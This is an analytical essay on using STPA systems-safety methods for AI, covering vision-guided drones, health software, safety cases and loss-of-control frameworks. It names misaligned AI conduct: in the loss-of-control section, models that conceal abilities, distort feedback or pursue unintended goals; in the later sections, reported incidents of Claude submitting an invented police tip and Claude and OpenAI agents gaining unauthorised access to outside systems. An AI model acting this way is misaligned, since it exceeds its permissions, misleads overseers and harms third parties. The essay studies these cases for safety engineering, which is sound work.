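Leveson and Thomas co-wrote *Integrating Vision Systems and STPA for Robust Landing and Take-Off* (Banik, Kim and colleagues, 2024) with a team from the University of Illinois and MIT. The study analyses how a drone that takes off and lands vertically uses a camera to find its landing pad. The pad is marked with an AprilTag, a square printed marker that resembles a simple QR code. Software can recognise these markers with conventional image processing, so the analysis does not depend on machine learning, but a learned vision system would occupy the same place in the control loop.

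The losses include damage to the drone or its surroundings, lost reputation, lost ability to run future tests and failure to collect data. The six hazards include flying too close to objects and landing outside the authorised area.

In the control structure, a human pilot enters the route and landing site at a ground station and has to switch autonomy on, since it is off by default. A guidance controller turns the plan into targets for the autopilot, which drives the motors and control surfaces. Cameras and other sensors send information back. The pilot can override the autopilot. Earlier STPA studies of such aircraft mostly stopped at this level, but Banik and colleagues expand the diagram to show the vision processing.

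For example, if poor light made the vision software misjudge where the marker is, the guidance controller would command the drone to descend in the wrong spot. That command is the unsafe control action, and the autopilot would follow it accurately. An engineer who tested only the autopilot would find nothing wrong with it. Banik and colleagues propose safeguards for both the vision system and the controller that keeps the drone stable in hover.

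They assume that different teams developed the aircraft and the autopilot independently. The XQ-58A and its agents also came from separate programmes. A team can show that its own controller is stable under the conditions it expects, but those conditions may not hold once the controller is connected to the rest of the aircraft.

### Health software at Veterans Affairs

In 2025 the group published several reports on software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides healthcare to former members of the armed forces. One used STPA to study its health information technology, including clinical decision support. This is software that advises staff as they treat patients, for example by warning that two drugs conflict. MIT's summary lists seven systemic factors behind recurring weaknesses:

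- unused or delayed feedback
- reactive monitoring
- limited resources
- inadequate oversight
- competing priorities
- no clear ownership of clinical rules
- insufficient learning from past events

The summary does not mention machine learning, and its reference to clinical rules suggests that at least some of the software followed instructions people had written. The study is therefore evidence about how a large organisation supervises automated advice, and only indirectly about AI. But a hospital that used a learned model would also need someone who would notice bad advice and had the authority to correct it.

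A case in Leveson's white paper shows how unclear responsibility can harm a patient. A nurse did not give a drug before an operation because similar operations had never needed it. The procedure was new to the hospital, nobody had told the nurse about the change, and the electronic record did not specify who should give the drug. Everyone involved thought someone else was giving it. Three such events had occurred at the hospital before investigators used Leveson's approach to find the causes.

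The VA study recommends new oversight roles, more proactive monitoring and better coordination with software vendors. *A Safety Management System for Health Information Technology (HIT)* (Leveson, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a permanent programme to identify hazards before they harm patients. A third report, by Leveson and Stephen Powell, examines the VA's troubled move to Oracle Cerner's commercial electronic health record. They report a 39% defect rate in the system's clinical data dictionary, and usability flaws that contributed to patient deaths. They also fault the VA for excluding clinical experts from the purchase and setting unclear requirements. Cost estimates rose from $16 billion to $50 billion.

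### The dispute over safety cases

Leveson's preference for early analysis also explains why she opposes safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. In 2018 and 2020, she argued that preparing one after the design is finished invites confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The developer wants approval, and a major redesign would be expensive by then. She and Thomas added in 2023 that late checks encourage engineers to find small patches they can argue are "safe enough". She wants hazards to shape the design from the start. An STPA analyst assumes the system can cause a loss and looks for ways it might do so.

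The XQ-58A analysis supports Leveson's point about timing, since Bowers and Thomas found problems that were easier to fix during design. It doesn't test her claim about bias, because they were looking for hazards and did not have to argue that the aircraft was safe.

Defenders of structured assurance can answer that a developer need not wait until the end. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, which calls for an evolving set of safety cases covering design decisions, risk assessments, tests and safeguards. Every claim needs evidence and reasoning, so reviewers can see what the developer relies on and challenge it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, likewise start from the principles of classical assurance and consider how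 to apply them to AI.

This is a good reply to the objection about timing but a weaker one to the objection about bias, because a company that updates its argument every month still wants to reach the same conclusion. Independent reviewers who can reject the argument are a better protection against bias. Leveson's alternative produces a list of hazards and constraints, which does not establish that the safeguards are good enough. Somebody has to make that judgement and give reasons for it, and the result will look much like a safety case. A developer could use STPA to find the hazards early and a safety case to record how the design deals with them.

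### The National Academies' approach

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, start from functional safety. This is an established practice in which engineers identify hazards, estimate the likelihood and severity of each, add safeguards, test the system, and then monitor it in use. Leveson also wants to find hazards early, but she objects to estimating likelihoods for software. She thinks that redundancy and failure mode analysis, two of the basic tools the Academies list, do little against design errors. Like her, the Academies concentrate on safety-critical systems, and they leave the wider debate about AI safety to a separate note.

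In both approaches, engineers must design the whole system around imperfect parts. The National Academies say that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect. If a car's vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and approach until it can see better. At night it could also turn up its headlights.

The Academies discuss how to build the learned component in more detail than the MIT studies do. A conventional component has a written specification, but training examples serve as the specification for a learned one, so designers need to state how much data it requires and what variations the data must cover, such as weather or the speed of other vehicles. The component must also report its uncertainty accurately. If it predicts a set of places where a pedestrian might go next and gives a 99% probability that the set includes the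 right one, that must be true 99% of the time. Even then, a component that makes ten such predictions a second will be wrong once every ten seconds on average, so the rest of the system must be able to handle these errors.

The Academies also want each learned component to have a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar to process reliably. But a network learns only the features that help with its training task. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. A detector may therefore miss a new kind of object that differs only in features the network never learned. The Academies conclude that engineers cannot check before deployment whether the training data covered all the important kinds of variation. STPA has a similar limit, because it misses contexts that no analyst thinks of.

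One of the Academies' recommendations conflicts with Leveson's early research. The Academies suggest having several teams write the requirements independently and treating good agreement between them as an important sign that the requirements are valid. But the programmers in the Knight and Leveson experiment shared mistakes, and teams writing requirements could likewise all overlook the same hazard, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

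The Academies want developers to redesign learned components so that they keep a verified level of accuracy in all their intended conditions. Leveson's argument implies that this would not be enough, since even a perfectly accurate agent would have left the XQ-58A's remote pilot without a clear indication of who was flying. STPA alone would not have been enough for that aircraft either. The Academies warn that controllers trained by reinforcement learning can become unstable and crash, and that simulated training may not match real conditions. Bowers and Thomas found that the command limiters would not stop growing oscillations, but engineers would still have to test the agent to learn how often it produces them.

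## How others have applied STPA to machine learning and frontier AI

Researchers outside MIT have also applied Leveson's ideas to AI, looking more closely than the MIT researchers did at how people build and supervise learned models. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from *Engineering a Safer World* to AI. Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, thought AI researchers and policymakers had yet to absorb these lessons.

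Dobbe illustrates Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety with software that predicts criminal activity. Developers can adjust the model until its outputs pass a fairness test, but officers still decide what to do with the predictions. If they already over-police certain neighbourhoods, they will go on making more arrests there, and those arrests may become training data for the next model. The bias comes from the loop between the police and the model, so correcting the model alone doesn't remove it. Dobbe wants analysts to treat the source of the data and officers' use of the predictions as part of the system.

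Another lesson is that probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk. Training makes desirable outputs more likely, which can reduce unsafe outputs but cannot rule them out. Dobbe would instead check the four conditions for control that Thomas also uses: a goal, a way to act, a way to observe and a model of the process. He applies them to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The system influenced decisions, so it had a way to act. But it relied on illegitimate inputs, did not represent what a false accusation does to a family, and had no safeguards. A constraint against unjustified accusations would have required a proper way to contest them.

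Dobbe says analysts would "naturally" have identified such hazards if they had included the effects on people. But he wrote after the scandal, so the case illustrates the approach without testing it.

### Analysing how people build a model

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, went through all four steps of STPA for three AI systems:

| System | Type of model | Who acts on the output | Example of a loss | Example of an unsafe control action |
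|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies | Linear regression | A clinician | Death or injury of a baby | The data team selects variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis |
| Insulin dosing for diabetes | Reinforcement learning | An automatic pump | Death or injury of the patient | The pump does not release enough insulin at the right time |
| Image generation for storyboards | Text-to-image model | An artist | Less creativity or diversity | Developers set the threshold of a safety filter badly |

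Rismani and colleagues adapted STPA mainly by analysing how a system is developed as well as how it is used. They drew three control structures for each system, which together cover data collection, model building and operation. In the development diagrams, most of the controllers are teams. Their commands are decisions, such as which data to include, and their feedback includes test results. Rismani and colleagues also widened the list of losses to include loss of privacy, autonomy and creativity, using published catalogues of the harms that algorithms cause.

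The sepsis case shows why the analysis should include development. The model is supposed to raise the alarm before a clinician suspects sepsis. If its training data include signs that a clinician was already suspicious, such as a blood test ordered by a worried doctor, the model can learn to detect the doctor's worry. It would then score well on past records but give little warning on a ward. Experienced data scientists already look for this mistake, which they call leakage, so STPA deserves no special credit for finding it. The STPA diagram also records who could have caught it. Rismani and colleagues found that feedback was often missing between the people who assemble a dataset and those who later train a model on it.

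They also found that the same software can occupy different places in the control structure. The sepsis alarm is feedback if clinicians may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, it becomes a command and the software partly controls the clinicians.

Rismani and colleagues conclude that STPA needs only a few adaptations for AI, and they wrote a guideline called PHASE based on their experience. Four graduate students tried an early draft. The study shows that analysts can carry out STPA's steps, but it did not run a competing method or compare the hazards it found with later accidents, so it does not show that STPA finds more hazards than other methods. None of the three systems they analyzed was an agent, meaning a model that pursues a task through a series of its own actions.

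### Loss of control

In AI safety, loss of control usually means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The phrase is broader in STAMP, where any violated safety constraint is a failure of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses the STAMP meaning to organise the causes of loss of control in the AI safety sense.

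Barrett and colleagues start from a simple control loop in which a human controller, such as the staff of an AI provider, supervises a process that contains an advanced AI. The staff can update the system, restrict it or shut it down, and they learn what it is doing through monitoring. Barrett and colleagues ask how the AI's characteristics could make each part of this loop fail. The result is a table of prompts for analysts to use when they write loss scenarios.

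Some causes lie with the people. Staff may know that they should shut a system down but refuse to because their company depends on it. They may relax a safeguard after a period without accidents that was only due to luck. They may also react too slowly to a system that works much faster than they do. Their process model can also be wrong. They might overestimate the AI and give it work it cannot do, or underestimate it because it concealed abilities during testing.

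Other causes lie with the AI. It may have goals that its designers did not intend and follow commands only when they do not interfere with those goals. It may distort the feedback that staff rely on. Barrett and colleagues also include the case where the AI disobeys because it has correctly recognised that the command would create a hazard. An operator who sees only the disobedience may not know its cause.

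They tried the table on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in online chats, and found it "straightforward to apply". They also cite Simon Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) as evidence that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they cover only one kind of control loop, and only during operation. They leave out groups of interacting agents, systems that improve themselves, and AI acting as the controller, and they did not compare STPA with alternatives. They also say that the framework does not try to address alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people intended, even though misaligned goals appear throughout their table. An analyst can therefore use the framework to record misalignment as a possible cause, but would need other methods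 to find out whether a particular model is misaligned.

### When the controller is a learned model

The insulin system does use a learned model as its controller. STPA analysts normally explain an unsafe command by examining the controller's process model and control algorithm. For the A320 at Warsaw, engineers could find both in the software's design, including the rule that decided whether the aircraft had landed. A neural network contains no such rule for them to read. Rismani and colleagues note that developers choose the data and architecture but don't control what the model learns, and sometimes don't understand it.

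They call the insulin controller's map of its environment its process model, and its reward model its control algorithm. The second label is doubtful because rewards usually guide training, and the trained network then chooses doses without using them. An engineer can learn from the reward function what the training encouraged, but the network may behave differently.

This makes it harder to write loss scenarios. If the controller orders too much insulin, it may have misjudged the patient's blood sugar, or it may have estimated it correctly and chosen the wrong dose. Better sensors might prevent a misjudgement, but the controller needs retraining if it chose badly. A tester who sees only the readings and the doses cannot easily tell which error occurred.

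The requirements are also harder to find. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) discusses software that allocated extra care to high-risk patients. Its developers used past healthcare costs as a measure of how ill people were. The US health system spends less on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias, and nobody had written a requirement to disadvantage anyone, but the requirement was implicit in the quantity they trained the model to predict.

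A learned controller's behavior can also change without anyone rewriting its rules. Retraining alters it, and a language model may answer the same request differently when the surrounding text changes. Analysts can update the control structure to reflect such changes, as Rismani and colleagues suggest, but findings about one version may not apply to the next.

Much of STPA still applies despite these difficulties. An overdose is a loss whether a written rule or a neural network chose the dose, so the first step stays the same. The second step needs extra controllers, such as the teams that choose the data, but no new concepts. The four types of unsafe control action also carry over, because they describe commands regardless of how the controller produces them. The fourth step changes most. Analysts can still list scenarios, but they need to test the model in many contexts to learn which scenarios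 it is prone to. They also need to monitor it in use and retest it after each update.

Tests cover only some contexts, so engineers have good reason to enforce constraints outside the model where they can. A fixed cap on insulin would apply regardless of what the network had learned, though it would not prevent a dose that was too small. Dobbe makes a similar point about a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing the road. Investigators found that the car's automation could not identify the lorry and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe says the manufacturer should either make such scenarios detectable or use the vision system only where its errors are not dangerous.

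### An illustration: the false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude, the company's AI model, acted in unintended ways on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact.

*Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts one incident in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was tasked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was about an unsolved killing and included a Philadelphia police tip form. Claude submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached investigators.

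This is only an illustration of how STPA might apply, and it does not come from Anthropic. The losses would include detectives' time and harm to an innocent person who came under suspicion. The hazard is that police hold a false statement that appears to come from a witness. Claude is one controller, since it operates the browser. The staff who set its task and internet access are another, and the managers who decide the rules for such tests are above them. Claude's unsafe control action was to submit invented information to an organisation that might act on it. The staff's was to let an agent act on random live pages without limiting what it could send.

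According to Brinsa, the instructions told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms in general. The rule about destructive submissions could have covered the police form, but it left Claude to judge what was destructive. The missing constraint might be that an agent must not send anything to a real organisation unless a person has approved that kind of message.

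Feedback was also slow. Claude submitted the tip in July, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). During those two months, staff had no reason to change the instructions.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This ranks highest on the four-step scale that Leveson proposed for rating controls, because an agent without a connection cannot submit a form to anyone. Blocking submissions to all but approved sites would rank second, live monitoring third, and a better-worded instruction last. With the suspension in place, the company can no longer test how its models behave on live sites. The suspension also covers only evaluations, and some of the unintended actions happened in ordinary internal use.

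Engineers also have to check that a system meant to be disconnected is actually disconnected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and the company didn't find the fourth case, from January, until August.

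### Does safety belong to the model or the system?

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes such incidents to poor operational security in the system around the model and to two alignment problems in the model itself, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. People who draw on Leveson's work disagree about how much problems in the model itself matter.

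In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, Snover (2026) argues that AI is a component and that only systems can be safe or unsafe. Snover, a software engineer, wrote the essay after attending a STAMP workshop at MIT. He compares an AI model to a hard disk. A system is unsafe if one disk holds a hospital's only copy of its patient records, but the same disk may be fine if the records are replicated elsewhere. A model that can only answer "hot dog" or "not hot dog" can do little harm, however intelligent it is. The same model could do more harm if it gave diagnoses in a rural emergency room with no doctor supervising. Snover thinks that debating whether models are safe in the abstract takes time away from designing real controls.

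Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, makes a related point about OpenAI agents that gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, during an evaluation. Singh objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it implies that the agents' autonomy caused the breach and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that allowed it.

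Snover's hot dog example works because the engineer has limited the model to two outputs. An agent with a web browser has so many possible outputs that nobody can list the harmful ones in advance. Snover partly concedes this difficulty, saying that a hard disk comes with published error rates but AI developers cannot yet supply figures that an engineer could design around.

In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, doubts that safety engineers' methods carry over to advanced AI at all. Long says that anyone who tries to apply them runs into unsolved scientific questions in agent foundations, a field that studies the basic theory of goal-directed systems. Engineers begin by drawing a boundary around what the designer can control. If the boundary is too small, they overlook risks they are responsible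 for, and if it is too large, they have to answer for risks they cannot control. They then usually assess the system under stated conditions and for its intended use.

A capable agent makes each of these choices harder because it can send messages, run programs and affect organisations that the analyst placed outside the boundary. In the four security tests, the intended boundary was the simulation, and a correct configuration would have kept the models inside it whatever their dispositions. But Anthropic also mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a faulty barrier does not explain that case. They could have restricted the model more tightly, but once it had access, the outcome depended partly on its dispositions.

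Leveson prefers removing hazards to guarding against them, which already makes the properties of components part of safe design. A model less prone to harmful behavior is a better component in this sense, even if engineers still cannot call it safe without knowing how it will be used. Kroll and colleagues similarly call good test results on fairness, robustness and alignment necessary for responsible design but insufficient to establish safety.

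Barrett and colleagues answer the doubts about advanced AI by pointing out that STPA already handles people, who can also deceive their supervisors and pursue their own ends, and that a chief executive controls an organisation far more capable than any one person. They admit that AI may differ in its speed and in how widely it can deceive, and they leave open whether the approach extends to superintelligence. They add that if analysts cannot draw a workable control structure for a proposed system, that is a reason not to build it. This would be useful, but only if analysts recognise when their control structure is unrealistic.

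Kroll and colleagues also warn that organisations can perform risk management as an end in itself, and they criticise audits and documentation that nobody has shown to reduce risk. They are criticising practices that focus on the model, but a company could misuse STPA in the same way by presenting a finished analysis as proof of safety. Rismani and colleagues write that a poor analysis can justify unsafe designs or give outsiders "a false sense of assurance", and they want industry standards for what a good analysis contains. SAE J3307 now sets such a standard for STPA in general, but someone assessing a learned model would also need to check that the team's test results still apply to the version in use.
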